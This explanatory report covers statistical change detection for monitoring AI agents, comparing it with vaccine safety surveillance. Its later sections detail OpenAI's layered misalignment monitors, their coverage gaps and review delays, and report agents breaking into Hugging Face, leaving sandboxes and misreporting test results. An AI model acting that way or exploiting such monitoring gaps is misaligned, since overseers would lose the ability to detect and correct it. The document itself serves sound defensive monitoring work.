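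The information *I* measures how well one observation distinguishes "changed" from "not changed". It is the average, over observations made after the change, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each value is under the new conditions than under the old. Statisticians call it the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For normally distributed data whose mean shifts by δ standard deviations, it equals δ²/2, so a shift of one standard deviation gives *I* = 0.5 per day.

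The published tables show the same growth. Raising *h* from 5 to 6 increases the time between false alarms from 465 to 1,277 observations. The formula predicts an extra delay of ln(1,277/465)/0.5 = 2.0 observations, and in SAS's tables the delay rises from 10.4 to 12.4. The formula doesn't give an exact minimum, though, since for γ = 465 it gives a delay of 12.3, more than the 10.4 that the CUSUM achieves. Lorden's result applies as γ grows without limit, and it leaves out terms that still matter at moderate values.

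### Why a better signal beats a different threshold

Since γ enters the formula only through its logarithm, making false alarms ten times rarer adds about 4.6 days to the detection delay, however rare they already are. For the same reason, accepting more false alarms speeds up detection very little, which is more of a problem. If the company lowers *h* from 5 to 2, the delay falls from 10.4 days to 4.4, but false alarms go from one every 465 days to one every 19, according to SAS's tables.

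Suppose the company keeps its tolerance for false alarms but halves the noise in the daily figure, perhaps by correcting for the mix of tasks that customers run. The same update now causes a shift of two standard deviations, and *I* rises from 0.5 to 2. A CUSUM with *k* = 1 and *h* = 2.5 detects the shift in 3.3 days, with a false alarm every 358 days. This is faster than lowering the threshold and produces about a nineteenth as many false alarms.

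If the noise comes from examining only a sample of actions, halving it requires a sample four times as large. Reducing the noise also helps less once detection takes only a day or two, because no rule can raise an alarm before the next observation arrives.

Coverage affects the delay in the same way. Suppose the company counts confirmed cases of agents misusing credentials, which average two a week, and wants to notice if they double. Bourazas gives a version of the CUSUM for counts, which here adds up each week's count minus an allowance of (4 − 2)/ln(4/2), or 2.9. Each week provides 4 × ln 2 − 2 = 0.77 units of information. If the company accepts one false alarm in ten years, Lorden's formula gives a delay of about eight weeks. If it examined only a random fifth of its sessions, it would get a fifth of the information each week, and the delay would be about 40 weeks.

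### Weekly cycles, moving averages and late reports

So far, this section has treated the normal rate as constant and known. In practice the company has to estimate it, and small errors matter. An average taken from 16 ordinary days has a standard error of a quarter of a standard deviation. If the estimate is wrong by that amount, the effect on the CUSUM is the same as a small permanent shift in the rate. At *h* = 5, SAS's tables then give a false alarm every 139 days on average, instead of every 465.

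Consecutive days may also resemble each other, for example because one customer's project runs all week. In an example from Bourazas, a CUSUM designed to raise a false alarm every 200 observations raises one every 38 when the correlation between successive observations is 0.5. The usual remedy is to predict each value from the previous ones and apply the CUSUM to the prediction errors.

Public health agencies have to deal with all of this when they look for disease outbreaks. Infections rise and fall with the seasons, clinics close at weekends and laboratories report late. Two of the agencies' methods differ in how much history they use to decide what is normal. The Farrington method, developed in Britain for weekly laboratory reports, compares the current week with the same time of year in several previous years. It allows for a long-term trend and gives less weight to weeks that contained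 past outbreaks. In its simplest form, EARS, the Early Aberration Reporting System of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, compares today's count with the average and spread of counts over the previous seven days.

Weekly cycles can cause both false alarms and missed rises. Suppose the company's flag rate averages 21 on weekdays and 17.5 at weekends, for an overall average of 20. On weekdays, the extra half a standard deviation cancels out the CUSUM's allowance, so *U* no longer tends to fall back towards zero and false alarms become more frequent. At weekends, a real rise from 17.5 to 20 looks normal because it only brings the rate up to the overall average. Comparing Saturdays with Saturdays solves both problems, but leaves only one observation a week for each comparison. A company with little history can instead use all its data to estimate the typical difference between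 weekdays and weekends, then subtract it.

Comparing each day's figure with a recent average is useful when traffic is changing for harmless reasons, but it can also hide a slow problem. Suppose the flag rate rises by a tenth of a standard deviation every day, going from 20 to 32 over 60 days. The average of the previous seven days rises too, about four days behind. Today's figure therefore stays about 0.4 standard deviations above that average, and will hardly ever cross a limit of three standard deviations except by chance.

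One version of EARS leaves a two-day gap between today and the seven days it uses for comparison, so that the first days of an outbreak don't immediately raise the average. In the example, the gap increases the difference only from 0.4 to 0.6. The company would do better to add a second comparison, against a fixed average from a period that its engineers have checked. It can then use the recent average to detect sudden jumps and the fixed one to detect drift. It should replace the fixed average only after someone has explained the change.

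Late reporting makes the most recent counts too low. Suppose users eventually report 40 problems for a typical day, but only half the reports arrive that day and the rest take up to two more days. If problems double to 80, the company has only 40 reports by that evening, so the day looks normal when compared with the usual final total of 40.

The first day's count should be compared with the 20 reports that usually arrive that day. If reports arrive independently, that number has a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5, so 40 reports are about 4.5 standard deviations too many and the company can raise an alarm the same evening. If it waits two days for the full count, the excess is 6.3 standard deviations. Waiting helps the company detect small increases, but large ones already show up in the incomplete data. Either comparison requires the company to record when each report arrived as well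 as when the problem happened.

### Raising an alarm while a model is writing

The same methods can work within a single answer, where each new token is an observation. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, studied how many tokens a language model produces between the start of a hallucination (a passage not supported by its source material) and the alarm. People had marked the unsupported passages in the 2,700 test answers, 943 of which contained at least one. The detectors used 33 measurements per token, such as the probability the model had assigned to it.

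Itkin set every detector to raise one false alarm per 100 correct tokens on average. The best detector was a neural network that carried information from token to token, much like a CUSUM with a learned score. It raised the alarm after 11 to 13 tokens, compared with 31 for a simple classifier that judged each token alone. A more flexible classifier without memory took 18 tokens, so most of the improvement came from scoring each token better and the rest from memory.

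These delays count only the hallucinations that the detectors caught, fewer than a third of the total. Including the missed ones raises the delay to between 56 and 66 tokens. An average unsupported passage lasts only about 11 tokens, so the alarm often comes after it has ended. The false alarm limit of 1% per token was also generous. A typical answer has about 120 tokens, so roughly 70% of correct answers would get at least one false alarm if false alarms were independent across tokens.

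Itkin uses Lorden's formula to calculate a minimum delay of ln(100)/3.5, or about 1.3 tokens. This figure is somewhat uncertain because the 3.5 comes from a simple normal model of the 33 measurements, which Itkin considers a poor fit when used in a CUSUM. The formula is also least reliable for predicted delays this short. The comparison between detectors is stronger evidence than their distance from the theoretical minimum.

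Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, take a simpler approach. A separate model scores the answer as the LLM writes it, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a fixed threshold. They choose the threshold by running the monitor on examples already labelled safe or unsafe. For a 5% limit on false alarms and 999 safe examples, their basic method picks the most sensitive threshold that flags no more than 49 of them, since (49 + 1)/1,000 is 5%. This keeps the false alarm rate within the limit on average. A stricter version keeps it within the limit with a chosen level of confidence, but catches fewer problems.

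Schirmer and colleagues compared these thresholds with "e-valuators", an existing method that adds up evidence over the whole answer. The monitors had to flag wrong solutions to mathematics problems by Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, and by a Mistral model, which solved 26%. The simple thresholds flagged wrong solutions about halfway through the solution. The e-valuators caught more of them, but much later. Here too, the delay counts only the wrong solutions that each monitor caught, so the e-valuators may appear slower partly because they caught harder cases that take longer to recognise.

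A fixed threshold does very well here even though the Shewhart chart did very badly, probably because the scoring model processes all the text written so far at each step. Each score therefore includes the earlier evidence, whereas a daily flag rate covers only that day.

The share of errors the monitors caught depended heavily on the quality of the score. With a scoring model trained for the exact task, they caught nearly all the harmful answers in one collection. With a general-purpose safety classifier, they caught fewer than 80% of the harmful answers in conversations where people had tried to provoke them. In another test, on mathematics, Schirmer and colleagues replaced the scoring model with the writing model's own confidence in its words, which takes almost no extra computation to obtain. At a false alarm rate near 30%, the share of wrong solutions caught fell from over 90% to about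 50%.

The false alarm limits in that test ranged from 5% to 50%, far above the 0.01% that the company's four reviewers could handle. To set a threshold for a 0.01% limit with the basic method, the company would need at least 9,999 safe examples and could flag none of them. The guarantee also holds only if future conversations resemble the labelled ones. When a new kind of customer arrives, the company has to label new examples and set the threshold again.

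### What a mathematical guarantee covers

*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes a system that estimates where the risk comes from as well as whether it has increased. The system predicts how an AI system will interact with its surroundings, compares the prediction with what happens and updates its estimates of the risk from the data, the hardware and the model. It separates fast changes in behaviour from slow changes in these underlying risks, and can restrict the use of a component whose estimated risk is too high.

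Banerjee and Raju present theorems on detection delay, false alarms and keeping risk within a budget, each under stated assumptions. The theorems can't show that these assumptions hold for a company's agents. For example, the published run lengths for the CUSUM are correct for independent data but misleading for correlated data.

The assumptions are harder to check for CENTRY, because it infers the risks from behaviour instead of observing the amount of harm directly. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that behaviour alone may not be enough to tell the three sources apart. For instance, corrupted data and a faulty model update could lead an agent to make the same mistakes. The paper's illustrative example can show how the parts of the system fit together, but not whether CENTRY detects real problems sooner than a CUSUM. A company could test that by running both on the same records of past incidents,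 with the same limit on false alarms.

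## Testing the same growing data repeatedly, as vaccine safety systems do

A CUSUM suits monitoring that has no planned end. But a company often has a narrower question, such as whether a new version of its agent causes more harm than the old one, and wants an answer within a few months. It can then test the accumulating data every week and still limit the total chance of a false alarm, using methods that medical statisticians developed for clinical trials and for monitoring new vaccines.

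### How repeated looks produce false findings

Suppose the company tests all the data since the release once a week at the 5% level. If the two versions are equally safe, any single test has a 5% chance of finding a difference anyway. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives the chance of at least one such false finding over several looks, and the stricter level that would keep the total at 5%:

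| Looks at the growing data | Chance of a false finding at the 5% level | Level needed at each look for a 5% total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

Twenty independent tests would have a 64% chance of at least one false finding. Twenty tests of the same growing data have only a 25% chance, because each test reuses the data from the earlier ones. But the chance keeps rising, to 37% after 100 tests and 53% after 1,000, and anyone who never stops testing will eventually find a difference that doesn't exist.

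Pocock applied the stricter level to a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, with five planned looks at the data. At the last look, tumours had shrunk in 23 of 67 patients on one combination and 31 of 59 on the other. In a single test, this difference would have been significant, with a p-value of about 0.04. With five looks, the threshold was 0.0158, so Pocock considered the result interesting but inconclusive.

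This method requires the company to fix the number of looks in advance. Error spending is a more flexible method in which the company sets a total error budget, usually 5%, and a rule for how much of it the tests may use by the time a given share of the planned data has arrived. *Post-approval safety studies of vaccines in pregnancy* describes an RSV vaccine study that uses error spending. One common rule allows 5% × *t*^ρ, where *t* is the share of the planned data. After a quarter of the data, the tests have used half the budget if ρ is 0.5, a quarter if ρ is 1 and a sixteenth if ρ is 2. A low ρ makes it easier to raise an alarm early and harder later, which suits a company that mainly fears a large and immediate rise in harm.

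### Comparing observed and expected counts

In 1945 Abraham Wald introduced the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which compares two hypotheses each time new data arrive. For a vaccine, one hypothesis is that it's harmless, so that the number of seizures, say, should match the number expected without it. The other is that the vaccine multiplies the risk by a chosen factor *r*. If the observed number is *c* and the expected number is μ, the evidence for the second hypothesis is

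*c* × ln(*r*) − (*r* − 1) × μ

The evidence is the logarithm of how many times more likely the observed count is under the second hypothesis than under the first. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of a miss, the statistician raises an alarm when the evidence reaches about 2.89 and declares the vaccine safe when it falls to about −2.25.

The test's conclusion can depend on *r*, which someone has to choose. Suppose doctors record 240 seizures when 200 were expected, an excess of 20%. With *r* = 1.2, the evidence is 240 × 0.182 − 0.2 × 200 = 3.8, which is enough for an alarm. With *r* = 2, it is 240 × 0.693 − 200 = −33.6, and the test would have declared the vaccine safe long before. Davis (2013) recalls in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* that the US researchers who first used the SPRT on vaccines reached opposite conclusions about the same product with two values of *r*.

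Martin Kulldorff, a biostatistician in the group, solved the problem by estimating *r* from the data. The best estimate is *c*/μ, which gives the maximised SPRT, or MaxSPRT:

*evidence* = μ − *c* + *c* × ln(*c*/μ)

if *c* is greater than μ, and zero otherwise. The formula always uses the value of *r* that fits the data best, so chance alone produces high values more often and the alarm threshold has to allow for that. Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, provide exact thresholds that keep the total chance of a false alarm at 5%. The threshold depends on how long the surveillance will last, measured by the expected number of cases.

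Suppose one seizure a week is normal among recently vaccinated children. Researchers plan to stop after 20 weeks, when 20 seizures would be expected, and won't raise an alarm on fewer than three cases. The threshold is then 3.29.

| Week | Expected so far | Observed so far | Evidence | Chance of at least this many if the vaccine is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.39 | 26% |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.77 | 14% |
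| 3 | 3 | 7 | 1.93 | 3.4% |
| 4 | 4 | 10 | 3.16 | 0.8% |
| 5 | 5 | 12 | 3.51 | 0.5% |

An uncorrected 5% test would raise the alarm in week 3. MaxSPRT raises it in week 5, when the estimated risk is 2.4 times the normal one. The two extra weeks are the price of being allowed to look so often. (It is slightly too high a price here, because the published thresholds allow for a test after every single case.)

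Without a minimum number of cases, a single seizure could set off the alarm if it came when the expected number was still about 0.01. Kulldorff and Silva found that, for a vaccine that doubles the risk, requiring at least three cases also raised the detection rate from 92.1% to 93.6% and cut the average time to an alarm, measured in expected cases, from 6.96 to 6.62. Because none of the allowed false-alarm probability goes to tiny counts, the threshold can be lower later on. Requiring ten cases raised the average time back to 6.96, and Kulldorff and Silva suggest a minimum of three to six.

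### Ten signals in three years

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a group of health care organisations run the Vaccine Safety Datalink (VSD), which links patients' vaccinations to their later diagnoses. Its programme of frequent testing, rapid cycle analysis, began in 2005. *Active surveillance for adverse events* (Yih, Fireman and colleagues, 2011) covers three years of this testing in a population of 9.2 million people. The researchers monitored five vaccines for five to seven possible harms each. Every week they updated the number of cases and compared it with the number in a comparison group or the number expected from background rates.

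Ten signals appeared, and nine were false, a precision of 10%. If each of the 25 to 35 pairs of vaccine and harm had the usual 5% overall chance of a false signal, chance alone would explain only one or two of the nine. Yih and colleagues also blame imprecise background rates, changes over time in how common a condition was or how doctors coded it, unsuitable comparison groups and errors in the medical records. Correcting for repeated tests does not fix these problems.

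Davis describes an early trial on old data in which the newer whooping cough vaccine seemed to cause more seizures than the one it replaced, although earlier studies had found the opposite. The health plans had probably started recording seizures more completely over the same period, and once the researchers adjusted for this trend, the newer vaccine appeared safer. An AI company that improves its logging in the same week as it updates its agent could likewise mistake better recording for an increase in failures.

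The one real signal concerned a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox, licensed in 2005. Researchers already knew from a 2001 study that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine could cause seizures, so they compared the combined vaccine with that vaccine and a chickenpox vaccine given as separate injections. Children given the combined vaccine had 1.98 times the risk of seizures (95% confidence interval 1.43 to 2.73), and the seizures peaked seven to ten days after vaccination. The CDC then recommended separate injections for the first dose in children aged 12 to 47 months, unless parents preferred the combined vaccine. The full study appeared in *Pediatrics* in 2010, according to the CDC's *About the Vaccine Safety Datalink (VSD)*.

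Surveillance can also be useful when it detects no problem. In 2005 doctors reported several cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, in people who had received a new meningitis vaccine. The weekly tests showed no increase, and Davis credits them with helping vaccination continue.

But the absence of a signal is reassuring only to the extent that the test could have found one. *Sequential and SequentialDesign* (Maro, Fireman and colleagues, 2018) includes a British trial of the method on flu vaccine and Guillain-Barré syndrome. The test raised no alarm over 533,110 doses in the 2013–14 season, but it would have missed a doubling of the risk about two times in three. The risk would have had to rise fourfold for the test to have a good chance of detecting it.

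### Weekly tests on old data

*Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* (Gandhi, Iannacone et al., 2025) reviewed 18 rapid cycle studies published between 2018 and mid-2024. Ten tested weekly and five monthly. Some Vaccine Safety Datalink (VSD) studies waited 12 weeks for medical records to become at least 90% complete. Testing weekly instead of monthly shortens the average wait for the next test by about 11 days, which is small compared with that 12-week delay. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers avoided the delay by estimating how many reports were still to come.

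Individual doctors can be faster than either. *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making* notes that case reports from Israel and the United States gave the first sign of heart inflammation in young men after mRNA vaccines. The planned rapid cycle analyses then helped assess it. Case reports are less useful for a harm that is common even without vaccination, because nobody can tell from a single seizure whether the vaccine caused it.

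The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a larger system, Sentinel, which draws on insurers' data for about 193 million patients, according to *Online Causal Inference with Application to Near Real-Time Post-Market Vaccine Safety Surveillance* (2021). Maro and colleagues describe a pilot on a known risk, swelling under the skin (angioedema) caused by a type of blood pressure drug. The researchers matched 288,908 new users of these drugs with as many new users of another treatment, beta-blockers. By the end of the first monitoring period, 349 users of the blood pressure drugs had developed angioedema, compared with 104 users of beta-blockers, about three times the risk. The researchers had planned for a maximum of 112 cases, so the first look already had four times the data they needed. The pilot confirmed that Sentinel can find a large known risk, but it barely tested repeated looks.

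Insurers also correct old claims. Error spending assumes that data already tested will not change, which *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* calls the "anchoring assumption". Sentinel's researchers can freeze the old data and accept its errors, or update it and weaken the guarantee that limits false alarms. AI companies face the same choice whenever they reclassify last month's alarms during triage.

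### The cost of looking less often

*Continuous Versus Group Sequential Analysis for Post-Market Drug and Vaccine Safety Surveillance* (Silva and Kulldorff, 2015) proves that for any schedule of periodic tests, some continuous test performs better. It recommends collecting data as often as possible and testing whenever new data arrive. Maro and colleagues give figures for test designs that compare two equally large groups of patients, one of which takes a drug that doubles the risk. Each design has a 90% detection rate and a 5% total chance of a false alarm.

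| Number of tests | Average cases before an alarm | Most cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| After every case | 44.2 | 112 |
| 4 | 50.4 | 92 |
| 2 | 57.5 | 84 |
| 1 | 78 | 78 |

Testing once at the end takes 76% longer than testing continuously to find the problem, but testing four times takes only 14% longer. If cases arrive at ten a month, testing four times instead of continuously delays the alarm by about 19 days. That delay may be acceptable if each test takes days of an analyst's time, which Silva and Kulldorff's comparison leaves out.

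Continuous testing takes longer to finish when the drug is safe, because it may need 112 cases instead of 78. Kulldorff and Silva consider this the least important drawback, since patients are taking the drug anyway and a few more months of surveillance costs little.

These tests use all the data since the start, so an extra look doesn't discard evidence as it did with the Shewhart chart, which became slower with hourly looks.

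### Tests that allow stopping at any moment

MaxSPRT needs a planned end. If the company reaches it without an alarm, it has no error budget left for further testing. Anytime-valid methods need no planned end, so the company can check the data as often as it likes and stop or continue whenever it wants. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) defines such a monitor as one whose chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a set level, however long it runs.

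Most of these methods use e-values, which are measures of evidence that average at most 1 when nothing is wrong. An e-value works like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets at fair odds that something has changed. Suppose a monitor normally flags 10% of an agent's tasks, and the company bets that the rate has risen to 20%. Each flagged task multiplies the money by 0.2/0.1 = 2, and each unflagged one multiplies it by 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. If the rate is still 10%, the average stays at $1, since 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (0.8/0.9) = 1. If the company raises an alarm when the money reaches $20, the total chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 1 in 20, or 5%.

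If the rate has risen to 20%, the logarithm of the money grows by 0.044 per task on average, and the alarm comes after about ln(20)/0.044 = 67 tasks. The calculation has the same form as Lorden's. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) uses it for a classifier with a 1% limit on false alarms and 0.05 units of information per observation, which gives about 92 observations. It also warns that the evidence stops accumulating if the change isn't the one the company bet on. A company that bet on 20% would usually lose money if the rate had risen to only 13%. A company that doesn't know what change to expect can split its first dollar between several bets.

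A confidence sequence gives a range instead, such as "between 8% and 14% of tasks". The company recalculates the range each time it checks the data, and there is a 95% chance that all the ranges contain the true value. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) uses a confidence sequence for models that continue to adapt to unlabelled data after release. The monitor first calculates a minimum for the model's error rate, then a lower confidence limit for that minimum, and raises an alarm when the limit exceeds a set tolerance. Both steps err on the low side, which controls false alarms but can delay real ones, and the paper tries to bring the minimum closer to the true error rate.

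*Who Drifted* (2026) compares an e-value method with older ones on a common problem in AI evaluation. Many companies use a language model, called a judge, to grade their system's answers, so a change in the grades may come from either the system or the judge. The experiments ran three detectors on the same stream of reference items, using two public datasets. A rolling test with no correction for repeated looks, which the paper calls the industry default, raised false alarms in 75% of the runs without drift on one dataset and 67% on the other. A calibrated relative of the CUSUM raised false alarms in 8% and 3% of these runs, but it detected a slight increase in the judge's leniency in only 8% and 40% of runs.

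The e-value method raised false alarms in 3% of runs and caught the lenient judge in 97% and 83%. On an artificial shift, it cut the detection delay from 295 steps to 120. Each rate comes from 60 runs, so 3% is about two false alarms, and the true false-alarm rate could be over 10%. The improvement in detection is much too large to be due to chance.

Real data may not meet the assumptions behind the false-alarm guarantee. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) ran e-value detectors on real streams of forecasts that did not meet them, and the detectors raised an alarm in all 135 runs at every threshold tested. The alarms triggered an automatic response that made the forecasts worse. The paper recommends reporting how often a detector fires on clean data alongside any claim that it is anytime-valid. A company can measure this rate before release by running the detector on a few months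 of uneventful logs.

### Where AI monitoring differs from vaccine safety

Vaccine researchers can calculate background rates from years of records, but a company with a new kind of agent may have only a few weeks of data. Suppose it believes that one harmful session a week is normal when the true figure is 1.5. In MaxSPRT, this error has the same effect as a vaccine that raises the risk by half. By Kulldorff and Silva's figures, the chance of a false alarm then grows with more data, from 49% if the test runs until the expected number of harmful sessions is 20 to 98% if it runs until 100.

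The definition of a seizure also changes little from year to year, whereas a revised monitor can immediately change what counts as a harmful session. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists other things that shift after release, including the users, their prompts, the documents and tools a model can reach, and its rules for refusing requests. Vaccines stay the same once on the market, but a company might update its AI agent 50 times a year. If it allows each version a 5% chance of a false alarm, it should expect up to two or three false alarms a year.

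The VSD also records who is in its population and who received each dose. A company can count sessions, but it may not know how many people they represent, and it learns only of the harm that its monitor or users detect. Gandhi and colleagues found no rapid cycle studies of products other than vaccines. They think the method suits vaccines because exposure is brief and the harm usually follows within a known period. An agent that deletes a database fits this pattern, but slow harm to a population does not.

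Some of these problems can be partly corrected. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* combines MaxSPRT with empirical calibration, which estimates the bias in a comparison from outcomes that the product could not have caused. A company could check whether an update to its agent seems to affect something unrelated, such as the number of users who mistype their passwords. If it seems to, the comparison is probably faulty.

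Unlike the VSD, companies can also decide at random who gets the new product. If half of all sessions use the new version of the agent and half use the old one, and the two versions are equally safe, each harmful session is equally likely to come from either half. The company doesn't need a background rate, and a busy week or better logging affects both halves alike.

Suppose the monitor used to find eight harmful sessions a day. If the new version doubles the risk, the monitor will find about four a day in the half running the old version and eight in the half running the new one. Continuous testing needs 44 cases on average, so it would detect the difference in about four days. This works only if the monitor catches the same share of harmful sessions from both versions. If the new version wrote down less of its reasoning, and this halved the share the monitor caught, the two halves would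 look the same.

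## Watching agents and training runs minute by minute

Developers need data from dozens of harmful sessions to compare two versions of an agent, but an agent can do serious damage within minutes in a single session, so developers also monitor agents as they run. They have particular reason to monitor the agents they use internally, which often run on models not yet released to customers and can access the company's code and research computers. OpenAI's internal monitoring is the best documented example, and it changed several times during 2026.

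### From the end of a session to the middle of one

In March 2026, OpenAI's monitor reviewed each session of its internal coding agents within 30 minutes after the session ended. According to the website LLMBase, the monitor used the full conversation, including the chain of thought, tool calls and their outputs, to classify the agent's behaviour and assign a severity. About 1,000 conversations raised alerts of moderate severity, and OpenAI's safety and security staff then reviewed them. At ten minutes each, those reviews would take about 167 hours, or a month of work for one person.

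The monitor flagged every conversation that employees had reported on their own, and others that nobody had reported. That is a good sign, although employees report only what they notice.

Reviewing a session after it ends works well enough for short tasks. If something goes wrong at a random moment in a one-hour session, the agent carries on for another 30 minutes on average, and the review follows within half an hour. In a three-day session, the agent carries on for 36 hours on average before any review begins.

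OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for hours, days or weeks. During limited internal use, it took unwanted actions that the company's earlier tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that follows the agent's whole trajectory, meaning everything it has done so far in the session. Judging actions one at a time can miss a series of steps that each look acceptable but together lead to something nobody would have approved.

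This monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether the agent may continue. The user is often the best person to judge the alert, since they know what they asked for and may already be at the screen. But they also want the task finished, and someone who has dismissed five false alarms may dismiss the sixth alert without reading it. A user who has left an agent running overnight won't see the alert until morning, although the pause prevents further damage in the meantime.

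To test the monitor, OpenAI reran a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. The model didn't necessarily misbehave in the same way the second time, so the before and after results are only roughly comparable. OpenAI made the first version of the monitor deliberately cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt users less often.

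On 20 July, OpenAI reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards since restoring access several weeks earlier. That record covers only monitored activity. Nine days earlier, OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face during evaluations that the company's misalignment monitors did not cover.

### Extending the coverage

In August, OpenAI began requiring monitoring for training and evaluations in which models use tools. The monitoring took roughly 20% as much compute as the work it covered, while Anthropic's newer constitutional classifiers add only about 1% to compute. Much of the difference probably arises because a chat classifier scores a short exchange, while an agent monitor has to follow hours of reasoning and tool output.

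OpenAI also paused training of its Astra model for two weeks and held back a larger run while it built new safeguards, according to the newsletter thezvi. If the computers stood idle, the two-week pause would cost as much as ten weeks of monitoring at the 20% rate.

By the end of October the monitoring covered every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward.) It also covered all internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and most work by models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. In November OpenAI said the monitoring covered all internal deployments that use tools.

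These statements describe which systems the company monitors, but some activity within those systems may still go unexamined. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports that before the expansion, outside researchers estimated that only 75% to 94% of the internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring.

### The four stages

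OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) divides the system into four layers, numbered 0 to 3, followed by a human response. As in other staged designs, each layer uses more compute per case than the one before.

| Layer | What it examines | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 0: activation probes | Patterns in the model's internal activity | Flagged activity goes to Layer 1, with a random 5% of the rest |
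| 1: model-based reviewer | The agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use | Suspicious cases go to Layer 2 |
| 2: investigative agent | The agent's full history and the purpose of its task | Serious cases go to Layer 3, or directly to a person |
| 3: automated investigation | Network logs, system records and past incidents | A person gets an alert if the evidence supports one |

OpenAI tunes the probes to miss as little as possible, even though this causes more false alarms. Diario TI adds that the company is still assessing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, so it also sends on a random 5% of the activity they don't flag.

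Suppose the company with a million agent sessions a day copied this design, with probes that flag 95% of the ten harmful sessions and 10% of the harmless ones. The reviewer would receive about 100,000 flagged sessions and another 45,000 from the random sample. The sample would increase the reviewer's workload by 45% but raise the share of harmful sessions that reach the reviewer only from 95% to 95.25%.

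The sample is much more useful for finding misbehaviour that the probes can't detect. If agents began to misbehave in a new way ten times a day and the probes missed every case, none would reach the later layers without the sample. The sample would include one case every two days on average. Each case the reviewer recognised would represent about 20 in the full traffic, so the company could also estimate the size of the problem.

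### Why the riskiest work skips the probes

Frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal Codex traffic skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer. NDTV Profit attributes this to "the sensitivity of the probes". That could mean the probes miss too much for OpenAI to rely on them to filter its riskiest work, or that they flag so much that filtering would save little compute.

The first explanation fits better with OpenAI's doubts about unfamiliar misalignment, because a model in the middle of training may well develop behaviour that nobody had seen when the company built the probes. In the example, skipping the probes would send all ten harmful sessions to the reviewer instead of 95.25% of them, but the reviewer would have to examine almost seven times as many sessions. That extra work could be worthwhile for a training run that might produce a dangerous agent, but not for an assistant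 that can only summarise meeting notes.

### What the reviewer and the investigators do

The reviewer looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations. It has the same context the agent had when it acted. Without the agent's instructions, it would have to guess whether a command was authorised, because the same command can be permitted in one task and forbidden in another.

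For frontier training and internal Codex, the reviewer checks the work at the end of each turn, when the agent finishes a stretch of work and hands back control. It also checks whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to free up space in its context window, the limited amount of text that a model can use at once. Neither happens on a fixed schedule. If a problem starts at a random point in a six-hour turn, the check at the end comes three hours later on average. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI is moving towards intervals of at most 30 minutes, which would reduce that average to 15 minutes or less.

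The reviewer's underlying model also affects what it catches. OpenAI compared monitors built on three versions of GPT-5.6, called Sol, Terra and Luna, and the Sol monitors detected significantly more cases. But the company had written the monitoring instructions to suit Sol, and it says this explains part of the advantage. A comparison between a cheap monitor and an expensive one is fairer if the instructions are first tuned for each.

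When the reviewer flags something, an investigative agent reconstructs what happened. It can read transcripts from earlier context windows, check what an evaluation was meant to test, and run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence. For example, an agent that attacks a server may be carrying out an assigned security test, and the investigative agent can find this out without involving a person.

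OpenAI uses separate investigators for security and alignment. The security investigator looks for incidents that may need someone to intervene, such as an agent leaving its sandbox or entering a system without permission. The alignment investigator looks for behaviour worth studying even when it poses no immediate danger. An agent that misreports its test results, for example, might interest researchers for months but doesn't need an urgent response. Keeping such cases out of the urgent queue improves its precision without discarding them.

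For sensitive work, the last automated layer compares the transcript with records from outside the conversation. If the transcript shows that an agent tried to contact an outside server, for example, the network log can show whether the connection succeeded. Alignment reviewers also compare reports from different cases to find serious failures and recurring patterns. Where OpenAI doesn't use this layer, the security investigator from Layer 2 can alert people directly.

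### Keeping the work going during a check

OpenAI's monitors run asynchronously during training, which means that the model continues working while they examine what it has already done. The run does not have to wait for an investigation to finish. (The company also leaves a model's reward unchanged when a monitor flags its work, so that training doesn't teach it to hide misconduct.)

An asynchronous monitor can't stop an action that takes only seconds, so other safeguards have to prevent the worst outcomes. OpenAI runs frontier training without live internet access and isolates it from the rest of its systems with sandboxes, virtual machines and network barriers. It also continuously uses its own models to attempt break-outs so that engineers can find weaknesses.

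These barriers lengthen the time available to detect and stop an agent. A monitoring loop that takes one hour is fast enough if an agent needs several hours to get through them after its first suspicious action, but it is too slow if a new model needs only ten minutes. The time limit for monitoring therefore depends on how well the containment holds against the current model, and engineers need to reassess it as models improve.

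OpenAI relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment. During deployment, when the model has access to real systems, the company relies more on alignment and on controls over what the model can do. It requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

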